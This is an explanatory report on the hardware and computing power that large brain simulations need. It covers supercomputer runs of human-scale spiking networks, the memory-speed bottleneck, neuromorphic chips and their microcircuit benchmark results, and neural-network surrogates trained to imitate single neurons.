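A process had to send its spikes to about 19,000 others on average, in messages that averaged only 357 bytes. Network links approach full speed only with packets of several kilobytes. A 357-byte message uses about 4.4% of a link's capacity compared with an 8-kilobyte packet.

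CerebroSim therefore combines messages. It arranges the processes in an imaginary three-dimensional grid, and each process communicates only with those in line with it along one of the axes. If 1,000 processes all sent messages directly to each other, each would have 999 partners. In a 10 × 10 × 10 grid, each has only 27, nine along each axis, and a message reaches any other process in at most three hops. At each hop, the program puts all the messages going the same way into one larger packet. With 294,912 processes in a roughly cubic grid, each would have about 200 partners.

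Extra hops delay a message, but signals between neurons aren't due immediately. In CerebroSim, the average delay is 76 steps after the spike. The program sends the most urgent spikes first and uses spare network capacity to send others early, while the processors keep calculating. Each receiving process stores an early spike until the step when it is due.

Feng and colleagues found that the whole simulation ran 59% to 262% faster with their method than with the usual alternative, a standard library routine that sends every process all the spikes, including those it doesn't need.

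#### Delivering spikes without collisions

Once the spikes have arrived, the cores that share a process's neurons can interfere with each other. Suppose a neuron's input is 10, and two cores want to add 1 and 2 to it at the same moment. Both read 10. One writes 11, then the other writes 12, and the first addition is lost. Programs often prevent this by locking the number while one core changes it, but locks make the other cores wait.

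CerebroSim instead assigns each neuron's input to a single core. Every core scans the full list of incoming spikes but updates only its own neurons, so no two cores change the same number. The repeated scanning adds work, but in tests on up to 576 nodes the program delivered spikes considerably faster than with locks.

#### Recreating synapses instead of storing them

Computers usually produce random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A program that chose a neuron's connections at random can therefore discard them and recreate them whenever the neuron fires. It computes the seed from the neuron's number and other details of the run, draws the same targets, weights and delays as before, delivers the spike, and discards the connections again. Izhikevich used the same idea when he recomputed his model's anatomy at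 every step.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 144 nodes with 0.78% of the brain's regions. A more compact index of the synapses reduced memory use to 65% of the original, and recreating the synapses reduced it to 21.8%, with little effect on the run time. They do not say outright whether the full run used the method. LineShine had room to store the synapses. At 8 bytes each, 100 trillion synapses take 800 terabytes, and the nodes had over 10,000 terabytes.

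Recreating synapses works only if they are random and never change. Once learning alters a synapse, the program has to store the change. It also couldn't recreate the connections of a particular brain, because no seed would produce them. At the 4.7 bits per synapse that Carlsmith cites, storing the strengths of 100 trillion synapses would take about 59 terabytes. Identifying which of 86 billion neurons each synapse comes from takes another 36 bits per synapse, or 450 terabytes. Regularities in the wiring might reduce this, but nobody knows by how much. The method therefore saves memory for brain-sized models, but probably not for emulations of a particular person's brain.

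#### How fast it ran

The main part of the calculation took about 2,900 seconds, but Feng and colleagues do not state how many seconds of brain activity it simulated or how long each time step was. The slowdown factor is therefore unknown, but it would be about 2,900 if the run simulated one second and about 290 if it simulated ten.

The run probably covered at least several seconds of brain time, unless the model does much more arithmetic than its description implies. The machine sustained 24.44 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 2,900 seconds, a total of about 7 × 10^19 FLOPs, or 700,000 per synapse. Updating a synapse 10,000 times a second, at 10 FLOPs per update, would take only 100,000 FLOPs per second of brain time.

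The paper does show how well the program uses additional nodes. In one test, the group increased the number of nodes from 144 to 18,432 and enlarged the network in proportion. Ideally, the run time would stay the same. The program kept 91% of the ideal speed, or 77% if the time for setting up and finishing is included. In another test, the group ran the same whole-brain model on more and more nodes. This is harder because any part of the program that isn't parallel limits the gain, as Amdahl's law describes. Quadrupling the nodes from 4,608 to 18,432 made the program about 3.8 times faster.

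A model of half the brain ran less efficiently on all 18,432 nodes, at 71%, because each node had so little to calculate that it finished before the messages from other nodes arrived. A whole-brain model would presumably fall to the same efficiency on about 37,000 such nodes, so a larger machine of the same design would soon bring smaller gains.

### The memory wall

CerebroSim reached about 1.1% of its nodes' theoretical peak of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The mouse cortex run used about 2% of Fugaku's measured speed on a standard arithmetic test. Each GPU in the Digital Brain had a peak of about 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s. It reached 1.7% of that peak in the part of the cycle with the most arithmetic, and less than 0.1% while adding up the incoming spikes.

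Limited memory speed explains these low figures more than bad programming does. A LineShine node's fastest memory can supply about 8 terabytes per second. In the time it takes to read 8 bytes for one synapse, the node's processors could do about 120 FLOPs, but a simple synapse needs perhaps 1 to 10 FLOPs when a spike arrives. If the program has to read each synapse from memory, the arithmetic units would be busy only about 1% to 8% of the time, even with the memory running at full speed.

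In practice, a GPU reads memory well below its full speed during a simulation. It reads quickly when the numbers it needs are next to each other, but the data for the neurons that fire in any one step, and for the cells they connect to, are scattered across memory. Lu and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the speed they reached and the theoretical peak to this scattering.

Engineers call the growing gap between the speed of arithmetic and the speed of moving data the memory wall. At the growth rates from Zanichelli and colleagues mentioned earlier, arithmetic becomes about 59,000 times faster over twenty years, but reading memory becomes only 110 times faster and the links between chips 29 times faster. A simulation that kept its processors fully busy at the start of that period could easily leave them almost idle by the end.

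Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than computing speed. NEC's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory in 2004 and could do 41 × 10^12 FLOP/s. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has 5,400 terabytes and can do 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is about 42,400 times the speed but only 540 times the memory. El Capitan could still hold 100 trillion synapses, at 8 bytes each, nearly seven times over. For simulations of point neurons on the largest machines, having enough memory is now a smaller problem than reading it quickly.

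Simulations with more detailed neurons don't necessarily avoid hardware bottlenecks. A 2020 analysis cited by Zanichelli and colleagues found that memory speed and the delay in sending messages were important bottlenecks in all the kinds of simulation it examined, from simple point neurons to compartmental models.

The wall greatly affects estimates of the computing power a brain model needs. The Digital Brain's GPUs had a combined peak of 1.26 × 10^17 FLOP/s. To run in real time at the same efficiency, it would have needed a machine 65 times as large, with a peak of about 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Counting event-driven operations as in the earlier worked example, with 47.8 trillion synapses and 7 spikes per second, gives about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A GPU cluster sized from that count would be about two thousand times too small.

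A supercomputer's advertised FLOP/s are therefore a bad measure of how well it can run networks like these, though the count can still be right as a measure of useful arithmetic. Recreating synapses from seeds is one way around the problem, since it replaces slow reading with arithmetic, for which the processors have spare capacity.

### Where the wiring comes from

The Digital Brain and CerebroSim runs show that existing machines can hold and run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. They are much weaker evidence about whether such a network works like a brain, because both groups had to estimate the wiring from brain scans.

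For the Digital Brain, the group scanned one of its own members, Jianfeng Feng. One type of scan showed how much grey matter each voxel contained, which determined how many neurons the model placed there. Another traced the bundles of fibers between voxels, but not which way they carry signals. The program chose the individual connections at random, with probabilities based on the scans and on anatomical studies, including some of cats.

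This leaves almost everything about the individual connections to chance. The fiber scan linked about 4 million pairs of voxels, while the model has about 24 trillion connections, or nearly 6 million for every pair. A second run with different random numbers would produce a network with the same statistics but entirely different wiring, so the model doesn't contain Feng's memories if they depend on which neurons connect to which.

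Lu and colleagues compared the model with Feng's brain using functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. While Feng rested, the model's signals had an average correlation of 0.93 with his. But the group had continually adjusted the strength of the model's synapses to match those same signals, so the high correlation mostly shows that the fitting worked.

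Feng's group also tested the model on a task in which a volunteer, one of the paper's authors, rated how pleasant 30 pictures were. The group used the volunteer's brain scan to estimate the input to the main visual area, and fed the model this input rather than the pictures themselves. The correlation between the model's signals and the real ones averaged 0.53 across the brain, but was only about 0.35 in the brainstem. A separate statistical formula, trained on the volunteer's real brain activity, then predicted the ratings from the model's activity. These predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with the actual ratings. The model thus passed some information about the pictures from the visual area to other regions, but it did not judge the pictures itself.

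Functional MRI is also a very easy test to pass. A voxel in the model's cortex contains over 800,000 neurons on average, so many different spike patterns would give the same signal. The group fitted the model using a network of only 200 million neurons and found that larger networks with the same settings produced very similar signals. If a network with less than a four-hundredth of the neurons can match the scans about as well, the match can't be evidence that the full model simulates its additional neurons correctly.

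CerebroSim has had less testing of this kind. Feng and colleagues modeled a healthy brain and one with epilepsy, and spikes in a sample of 5,638 neurons were more irregular in the epileptic version. They didn't compare either version with recordings from people, and they acknowledged an apparent mismatch between such simulations and functional MRI. They left out learning because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set its rules for a whole brain.

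The mouse cortex model draws on much better data about cell types and connections, because researchers can study mouse brains far more closely than human ones. But it too has fixed synapses, and it ran without a body or a task. Arkhipov told GeekWire that a model can run at this scale and still be incomplete or wrong, and that a realistic one would need far more experimental data than anyone has collected.

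## Chips built to run spiking neurons

The largest brain simulations use only 1% or 2% of a supercomputer's arithmetic capacity, mainly because of the time its processors spend waiting for data. A neuromorphic chip reduces the waiting by giving each of its many small cores its own memory for the neurons and synapses it handles. The cores also do little work unless spikes arrive.

SpiNNaker2, a chip from Dresden and Manchester, works this way. It has 152 cores, each with 128 kilobytes of memory (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, 2026). A timer wakes the cores at the start of every time step, usually 1 millisecond. Each core then delivers the spikes from the previous step and updates its neurons, as a supercomputer's node does. It sends out a packet of as little as 40 bits for each neuron that fires, and routers copy the packet only where the paths to its targets divide.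 When a core finishes, it goes back to sleep until the next step. The chip draws about 0.24 watts with all its cores asleep and 1.25 watts with all of them busy at full speed.

### Digital and analog designs

SpiNNaker2's cores are ordinary low-power processors, so they can run any neuron model that fits in memory. Intel's Loihi 2 instead has circuits dedicated to neurons and synapses, which limit it to a narrower range of models. It can hold about a million neurons, compared with 150,000 for SpiNNaker2, partly because Intel makes it with a newer process that produces smaller transistors. According to *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), networks on the chip must use low-precision numbers, with 8 bits for a synaptic weight.

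BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, models each neuron with an analog circuit instead of calculating its voltage. The circuit has a real voltage that rises and leaks away roughly as the neuron's equation describes, and only the spikes are digital. These circuits react much faster than cells do, so the first version, BrainScaleS-1, typically runs 10,000 times faster than biology, whatever the size of the network. Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, simulated a year of biological time in a network in 53 minutes.

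The drawback of analog hardware is that each circuit can serve only one neuron, while a digital core can update a thousand in turn. An analog network therefore can't have more neurons than there are physical neuron circuits (Heinemann and Schemmel, 2026, *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System*). BrainScaleS-1 is a silicon wafer 20 centimeters across. According to *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (Vogginger and Mayr, 2026), it has 384 chips with 512 neuron circuits each, and 224 inputs per circuit. A neuron with 10,000 inputs would need 45 circuits, so a wafer has room for fewer than 4,400 such neurons. A wafer has about 44 million synapses, so 10^14 synapses would take 2.3 million wafers.

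### The cortical microcircuit test

Designers often test their chips on networks of their own choosing, which makes the results hard to compare. The main shared benchmark is a model that Potjans and Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the patch of cortex under one square millimeter of surface, with about 77,000 integrate-and-fire neurons and 300 million synapses. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (Kurth et al., 2021) describes it as the smallest network with both a realistic number of synapses per neuron and a realistic chance that two neurons connect.

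*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), a review by many of the teams that took part, collects the results and compares the slowdown factor and the energy per synaptic event (the energy a run uses divided by the number of spikes that arrive at synapses). The model's neurons fire about three times a second, which gives nearly a billion synaptic events per second of brain time. The time step is 0.1 milliseconds, and a run should reproduce the firing statistics of a reference simulation. In the table, FPGAs are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular task.

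| Year | Hardware | Slowdown factor | Microjoules per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Ordinary processors, 3 nodes | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 | 4.4 |
| 2018 | One GPU (Tesla V100) | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2021 | One GPU (RTX 2080 Ti) | 1.06 | 0.25 |
| 2022 | Ordinary processors, 1 node | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2022 | 345 FPGAs (IBM) | 0.25 | 0.28 |
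| 2023 | One GPU (RTX 4090) | 0.27 | 0.074 |
| 2023 | 35 FPGAs (neuroAIx) | 0.05 | 0.048 |

In the 2018 runs, SpiNNaker, the predecessor of SpiNNaker2, used 5.9 microjoules per event, no better than ordinary processors, as first reported in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*. Rhodes and colleagues (2019) explain in *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* that the software had put only 80 neurons on each core and allowed 400,000 clock cycles for each step, so simulating 0.1 milliseconds took about 2 milliseconds. They changed how the software divided the work among the cores, and the same type of chip then ran the model in real time using about a seventh of the energy.

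Earlier tests of SpiNNaker on easier models, with time steps of 1 millisecond, had given 0.02 and 0.11 microjoules per event. Across all the tests, figures for this one chip design differ by a factor of about 300. Energy per synaptic event depends on the software and the model as much as on the chip, so a figure measured on a network the manufacturer chose is a poor guide to the energy other networks will use.

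On this test, specialized hardware leads GPUs mainly in speed. The neuroAIx cluster ran the model five times faster than the best single GPU, but used only about a third less energy per event. That GPU, a consumer graphics card, needed an eighth of the energy SpiNNaker needed in 2019.

BrainScaleS-1 isn't in the table because the full model doesn't fit on a wafer. Schmidt and colleagues cut it down to 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses, less than 1% of the original synapses. They calculated 0.012 microjoules per event, assuming that the system draws 2,000 watts, which they consider a worst case. The simulation ran 10,000 times faster than the brain, but setting up the hardware took about a minute, and changing the settings and running another 10 seconds of brain time took about 10 seconds. The speed is therefore useful mostly for long experiments.

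The microcircuit is also easier to simulate than a real piece of brain because its synapses never change. Replacing their individual weights with one average for each group of neurons leaves the tested statistics the same. Since the connections are random, a machine can also recreate them from random-number seeds instead of storing them, as the IBM system did.

### From a square millimeter to a whole brain

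The lowest energy in the table is 0.048 microjoules per event. At 10^14 events per second, which is 10^14 synapses that each receive one spike a second, a machine would need

10^14 × 4.8 × 10^-8 joules = 4.8 million joules per second

or 4.8 megawatts in real time, 240,000 times the brain's 20 watts. The best GPU result gives 7.4 megawatts, SpiNNaker's 2019 result 60, and the BrainScaleS estimate 1.2.

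These figures assume that the energy per event stays the same when the number of events grows 100,000-fold. This is probably optimistic, since spikes would have to travel between many more chips. The figures also assume point neurons without learning, and a firing rate like the microcircuit's. If neurons fired less often, the energy for updating their voltages would be spread over fewer events, so the calculated energy per event would be higher. The brain uses its 20 watts for learning and keeping its cells alive as well as for spikes, so the real gap is wider than calculated.

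Senk and colleagues think that FPGA designs, with further progress, could reach about 0.01 microjoules, which would cut the total to 1 megawatt. A large data center could supply any of these amounts except perhaps the highest, so energy use makes a brain model expensive to run but doesn't rule one out.

### A fruit fly's wiring on twelve chips

In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) at Sandia National Laboratories tested Loihi 2 on the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They merged synapses that joined the same two neurons, which left 15 million connections.

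Most of the fly's neurons have a modest number of inputs, but one has 10,356. A Loihi 2 core has 128 kilobytes for synapses, which was too little for some neurons with the usual storage method. The group solved this by rounding the weights to 9 bits, so that many inputs to the same neuron had the same weight. The core then stores one entry for each different weight, shared by every sender with that weight. This cut the largest number of entries for any neuron from 10,356 to 165, and the whole network fitted on 12 chips. The method sends more spike messages, and it would fail if each synapse had to learn separately.

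When the group stimulated about 20 neurons that detect sugar, Loihi 2 took 0.054 seconds to simulate one second. Brian 2, a common simulator for ordinary processors, took 4.4 seconds, 82 times as long. But very few neurons were active. In another test, the group made every neuron fire at a set rate:

| Spikes per second per neuron | Loihi 2 (seconds) | Brian 2 (seconds) | Advantage of Loihi 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
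| 0.5 | 0.19 | 10.1 | 54-fold |
| 5 | 0.95 | 10.7 | 11-fold |
| 40 | 5.8 | 14.0 | 2.4-fold |

The chips save time when neurons fire rarely, and human neurons probably fire rarely enough for this to help. However, Wang and colleagues measured only run times and did not compare the chips with a GPU.

By October 2026, a single inexpensive FPGA could run a larger fly network. *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) simulated the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, at an average slowdown factor of 0.87, slightly faster than real time. With very strong visual input, the factor rose to 1.08. The twelve Loihi 2 chips are much faster than this at low activity, but they evidently aren't needed to simulate a fly network in real time.

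Ye compressed each neuron's state from 41 bits to 24 to fit the neurons into the FPGA's memory. The average error in firing rates stayed below 0.25 spikes per second, but only about 42% of individual spikes matched those of the uncompressed version. That is accurate enough for studying overall activity, but whether it would be enough for an emulation depends on how much exact spike timing matters.

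### What the largest machines can hold

Hala Point, which Intel built for Sandia in 2024, has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, about 100 times as many as the fly run used. Intel says it can hold 1.15 billion neurons. Its stated maximum of 128 billion synapses allows only about 110 per neuron at that capacity. eeNews Europe reports that it can run that many neurons 20 times faster than a human brain, but that it is not intended for modeling brains. A Sandia researcher said in Sandia Lab News (2024) that his group was still developing algorithms that could use a system of this size efficiently.

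Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University unveiled in August 2025, has a stated capacity of over 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses, or about 50 synapses per neuron. According to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025), it draws about 2,000 watts and can "preliminarily" simulate the brains of animals up to macaques. A macaque has about 6 billion neurons, three times the stated capacity, so the macaque simulation can't include every cell. Holding 10^14 synapses would take about 1,000 Darwin Monkeys or 780 Hala Points. The 1,000 Darwin Monkeys would draw about 2 megawatts, close to the estimates based on the microcircuit.

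The largest SpiNNaker2 machine, in Dresden, has 35,000 chips. According to the abstract of a conference talk, *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (2025), it will be able to simulate up to 5 billion neurons in real time, or about 150,000 per chip. But in July 2026, Scholze and colleagues wrote that the software for large runs on the machine was still in development.

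Their chip's memory also casts doubt on the 5 billion. The chip has 19.8 megabytes, or about 130 bytes for each of 150,000 neurons, but a cortical neuron has thousands of synapses. The chip can connect to 8 gigabytes of external memory, though the software for spiking networks doesn't use it yet. Reading synapses from there would bring back the memory wall, because the two external links can supply at most 6.4 gigabytes per second. At 8 bytes per synapse, that is 800 million synapses per second, while the chip can process 1.8 billion synaptic events per second from its own memory.

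Claims about capacity can be even less reliable than this. BeBeez's *SpiNNcloud to deploy world’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer at Leipzig University* (2025) gives a minimum of 10.5 billion neurons for a machine with about 4,320 SpiNNaker2 chips. At 150,000 neurons per chip, it would hold about 650 million. Sandia has a smaller machine of the same type, with a more plausible capacity of 175 million neurons on 1,152 chips. According to Sandia News, it was first used for numerical simulation, such as calculating heat flow, rather than brain modeling.

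### Are special chips worth building?

BrainScaleS-1's circuits support only one neuron model and 4-bit weights. The low precision may be less of a problem than it seems, since 4 bits is close to the 4.7 bits that Carlsmith cites for a real synapse. Lost synapses are a more serious problem. Vogginger and Mayr describe how the program that places a network on the wafer may find no free circuit for some synapses and leave them out. Some of these losses come from the hardware's limited wiring and others from shortcomings in the program.

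High speed also makes communication harder. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (2025) reports that signals between chips take up to 1.3 microseconds. Because the neurons run about 1,000 times faster than biology, this is a delay of up to 1.3 milliseconds in brain time, most of the 1.8-millisecond delay in the fly model. In a much larger machine, where signals had to cross many chips, the delays could easily exceed those in a brain.

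*A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) reports that SpiNNaker2 took 5 to 12 microseconds per step on a small network, while a GPU and ordinary processors took 1 to 2.4 milliseconds. But transferring the network to SpiNNaker2 used 10 to 100 times as much energy as transferring it to the other machines. In short runs, this outweighed the energy SpiNNaker2 saved while running the network.

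The strongest argument against special-purpose chips is the progress of GPUs. Between 2018 and 2023, newer GPUs and software cut the energy needed to simulate the microcircuit more than sixfold. Senk and colleagues expect SpiNNaker2 to be about ten times as efficient as its predecessor, which would bring it to 0.06 microjoules per event, a level that a GPU had almost reached in 2023.

Designers reply that their chips are made with much older manufacturing technology than the GPUs they are compared with. SpiNNaker uses a process with 130-nanometer features, yet in 2019 it ran the microcircuit faster than a GPU made with a 12-nanometer process. BrainScaleS-1 uses technology introduced in 1999. Senk and colleagues argue that with modern manufacturing, designs like SpiNNaker and neuroAIx could plausibly run the microcircuit 100 times faster than real time, while even ten times will be hard to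 reach on conventional hardware. On a GPU, each time step of the microcircuit requires starting four small programs, and each start takes at least 2.5 microseconds, so the starts alone take at least 10 microseconds for every 100 microseconds of brain time, even if the arithmetic is instant.

This is a good argument that the designs are sound, but it extrapolates from a few results, and several of the review's authors build such machines. It also assumes that somebody will pay to make the chips with the newest processes, which is much easier to justify for GPUs because they sell in huge numbers.

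Schmidt and colleagues make a more modest case for analog hardware, suggesting it for long experiments or many repetitions and ordinary computers for exploring new networks. They also expect analog hardware's advantage to grow when synapses learn, because its circuits update all the synapses at once, while a program has to calculate each change. None of the microcircuit runs included learning, so they can't test this.

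## Neural networks trained to imitate single neurons

Supercomputers and specialized chips calculate a neuron's equations as the modeler wrote them. A surrogate model replaces those equations with a neural network trained to give the same output for the same input. People have cited the results as evidence both that a brain model needs far more computing power than the counting method suggests and that it needs far less.

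### The Beniaguev experiment

The best-known surrogate comes from *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), by Beniaguev, Segev and London at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. They started from a compartmental model of a large pyramidal cell in layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with 639 compartments and a dozen types of ion channel. Each compartment has one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse, which makes 1,278 inputs. They fed the model random spike trains and recorded when it fired and how the voltage in its cell body changed.

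They then trained artificial networks on these recordings. For every millisecond, a network received the recent input spikes and predicted the voltage and whether the cell fired. The largest were temporal convolutional networks, in which each unit combines a short stretch of recent activity from the layer below, using the same weights at every millisecond.

The group measured how well the network predicted spikes using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

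| Neuron model to imitate | Network | AUC | Voltage error (millivolts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1 hidden unit | 0.9971 | 1.23 |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | 1 hidden layer of 128 units | 0.9913 | 0.58 |
| Layer 5 cell with NMDA receptors | 1 hidden layer of 128 units | 0.9769 | Not stated |
| Layer 5 cell with NMDA receptors | 7 hidden layers of 128 units | 0.9911 | 0.71 |

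NMDA receptors account for most of the difficulty of imitating the neuron. They pass little current unless the voltage around them is already raised, so a synapse's effect depends on which of its neighbors have been active in the last few tens of milliseconds. Without these receptors, a single hidden layer was enough to imitate the cell, even though it still had all its branches and other channels. The 2021 journal version gives five to eight layers for the full cell and reports that the network also worked well on inputs very different from its training data.

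An AUC of 0.99 is less impressive than it sounds. Press coverage described it as 99% accuracy, but the cell fired only about once a second, so a network that never predicted a spike would be right in 99.9% of milliseconds. To turn scores into spikes, the group chose a threshold that gave false alarms in 0.2% of the silent milliseconds, or about two per second, twice the rate of real spikes. Many may be real spikes predicted a millisecond early or late, which this measure counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

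Beniaguev and colleagues report that the network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the compartmental model. An early version of the preprint put the speedup at about 2,000 times, according to a post on the forum of Numenta, an AI company.

### If every neuron is worth a deep network

A network with seven layers of 128 units has 896 artificial neurons. *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the brain research center where the group works, gives a range of 600 to 900 artificial neurons for one cortical neuron. Many readers concluded that earlier comparisons between brains and artificial networks had underestimated the brain by a factor of up to 1,000.

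Carlsmith worked out what the network would cost. Each unit looks back over 35 milliseconds, so the first layer does 1,278 × 35 × 128 multiplications per millisecond, or 5.7 million. The other six do 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or 3.4 million. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so the total is about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. For 86 billion neurons:

2 × 10^10 × 8.6 × 10^10 = 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s

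This is more than a million times Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 and about a quarter of the bound from Landauer's principle.

In the comments on St Jules (2021), *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, a forum discussion of the paper, Kokotajlo gave a much lower total of 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain, based on a guess that the network had 100,000 parameters. But his inputs, 10^8 FLOP/s per neuron and 10^11 neurons, multiply to 10^19 FLOP/s. The network also has about 10 million parameters, and correcting for this brings the total back to about 10^21 FLOP/s.

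Carlsmith called the result interesting but not strong evidence for very high estimates. It was a single new study, its networks had to predict both voltage and individual spikes very precisely, and a more thorough search might find a smaller network. He thought the figure could also be too low, since the compartmental model leaves out learning and may be too simple in other respects. He still considered dendrites the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to work out when neurons fire.

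The multiplication also treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell, but most neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum. Counting only the 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum gives 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

Even if the network is the right size for imitating the cell, the cell may do less useful computing than the network. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane might take a supercomputer, but you couldn't use the hurricane as one. A commenter on St Jules's post made a similar point about transistors. An accurate model of a transistor takes three equations with 22 parameters, yet in a digital chip the transistor acts as an on-off switch.

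Geoffrey Irving raised two further objections there. Nobody had run the comparison in reverse, by testing how many biological neuron models are needed to imitate an artificial network. If that also takes many, the factor of 1,000 partly reflects how different the two kinds of unit are, and he thought this difference alone could easily account for a factor of ten. He also noted that nobody had checked whether imitating 1,000 connected neurons takes a network 1,000 times as large as imitating one, since much of the detail in single cells might not affect what the group does.

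Beniaguev and colleagues suggested a direct test. If a layer 5 cell has the power of a seven-layer network, it should be possible to teach the cell to recognize handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for high estimates of the computing power needed to simulate the brain. Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, was very skeptical that a single neuron could do it.

### Why a successful network sets only an upper limit

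If a network with 10 million parameters imitates a neuron well, that many parameters are enough, but fewer might also work. Training may miss a good solution that exists, and a different design may need far fewer parameters. Beniaguev and colleagues made this point and released their data so that others could look for smaller networks.

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found one. Their model, the ELM neuron, has a structure closer to a cell's. Each input leaves a trace that fades, as a synapse's effect does. A small network with one hidden layer takes these traces and the values of 10 to 20 memory units, and computes how to change those values. Each memory unit's value also decays at its own rate, which training adjusts. A weighted sum of the memory units then gives the chance of a spike.

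A second version, Branch-ELM, first adds up neighboring inputs, as if they lay on the same dendritic branch, and passes only the sums to the small network. It used 8,104 parameters to reach the accuracy of Beniaguev's network, and one variant, with 45 branches of 65 inputs each, used 5,329.

The table compares the networks at that accuracy. An LSTM is a standard type of network with memory. The computing power figures assume that a network uses each parameter once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition. They leave out small extra operations, such as those that make the traces fade.

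| Network | Parameters | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 86 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | 10 million | 2 × 10^10 | 1.7 × 10^21 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 5.3 × 10^8 | 4.6 × 10^19 |
| ELM | 53,000 | 1.1 × 10^8 | 9.1 × 10^18 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | 1.6 × 10^7 | 1.4 × 10^18 |

All four networks imitate the same simulated cell on the same data, yet the estimate for the brain fell about 1,200-fold without any new knowledge about neurons. The first successful network was large mostly because it was a temporal convolutional network.

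Branch-ELM's success also supports Amodei's argument that dendrites mostly add up groups of inputs and apply a simple function to each sum. Accuracy fell when Spieler and colleagues assigned inputs to branches without regard to which inputs were neighbors, so the grouping matters. But the ELM neuron is still more complex than a point neuron. It needed far more memory units than the one or two variables of most simple neuron models, and its accuracy dropped sharply without the hidden layer.

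Even 1.4 × 10^18 may be too high, because the ELM networks recalculate everything each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, and a still smaller design may exist. It could also be too low for real neurons, because the networks were trained to imitate a model of a rat cell with fixed synapses.

### Whether surrogates really save arithmetic

A surrogate that runs 2,000 times faster than the equations doesn't necessarily do less arithmetic, so its speed alone doesn't show that brain simulation needs much less computing power. The temporal convolutional network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, whose neurons had hundreds of compartments each, did about 2.6 × 10^10 FLOPs per neuron for each simulated second. If those neurons are comparable to Beniaguev's, his network does almost as much arithmetic as the model it replaced.

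The speed must then come mostly from how well the arithmetic suits the hardware. A compartmental model has to compute its short time steps in order, but the network can process thousands of milliseconds at once because all the input spikes are known in advance. GPUs are very good at such large blocks of identical multiplications. This advantage partly disappears in a connected simulation, where a neuron's next inputs aren't known until other neurons have fired.

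Branch-ELM takes about 1,600 times fewer operations than a neuron in the mouse cortex simulation, but 13 times more than a Hodgkin–Huxley point neuron. An estimate of the brain's computing needs based on point neurons therefore has to rise to account for dendrites, while one that assumed hundreds of compartments for every neuron can fall by a factor of about a thousand, at least for this cell and this level of accuracy.

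### Surrogates for human neurons

Later work has moved to models of human cells. In *NOBLE*, Ghafourpour, Duruisseaux and colleagues (2025) trained a neural operator, a network that converts one function into another. Given the current injected into a neuron over about half a second, it predicts the voltage over the same period in one pass instead of step by step.

A real neuron responds a little differently each time to the same current, but a compartmental model always gives the same response. Modelers therefore fit dozens of variants to one cell, each with different channel strengths. NOBLE is a neural network whose inputs include the smallest current that makes a variant fire and how steeply the variant's firing rate rises as the current increases further. These inputs let a single network imitate 50 variants of one human inhibitory neuron, as well as ten that were not in its training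 data. Running it was 4,200 times faster than solving the compartmental model's equations.

In November 2026, Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues extended this from single cells to three types of inhibitory neuron in *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale*. They used one network per type and described each variant with six properties. The usual solver took 36,200 seconds to produce 10,000 responses one after another. The network took about 10 seconds on a consumer GPU, which made it 3,640 times faster. Processing responses five at a time accounted for nearly half of that speedup.

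The voltage error was only 1.7% to 2.7%, but spikes take up little of a voltage trace, so they have little effect on this measure. The error in the number of spikes was 12% to 19%. When the current was close to a cell's firing threshold, the network failed to predict any firing in 9% of cases, because a tiny voltage error there can determine whether a spike occurs.

These errors look better next to those of the compartmental models, whose spike counts differed from recordings of the real cells by 35% to 50%. A surrogate that matched its compartmental model perfectly would therefore still imitate the real neuron poorly. The comparison is rough because each cell had only one or two recordings.

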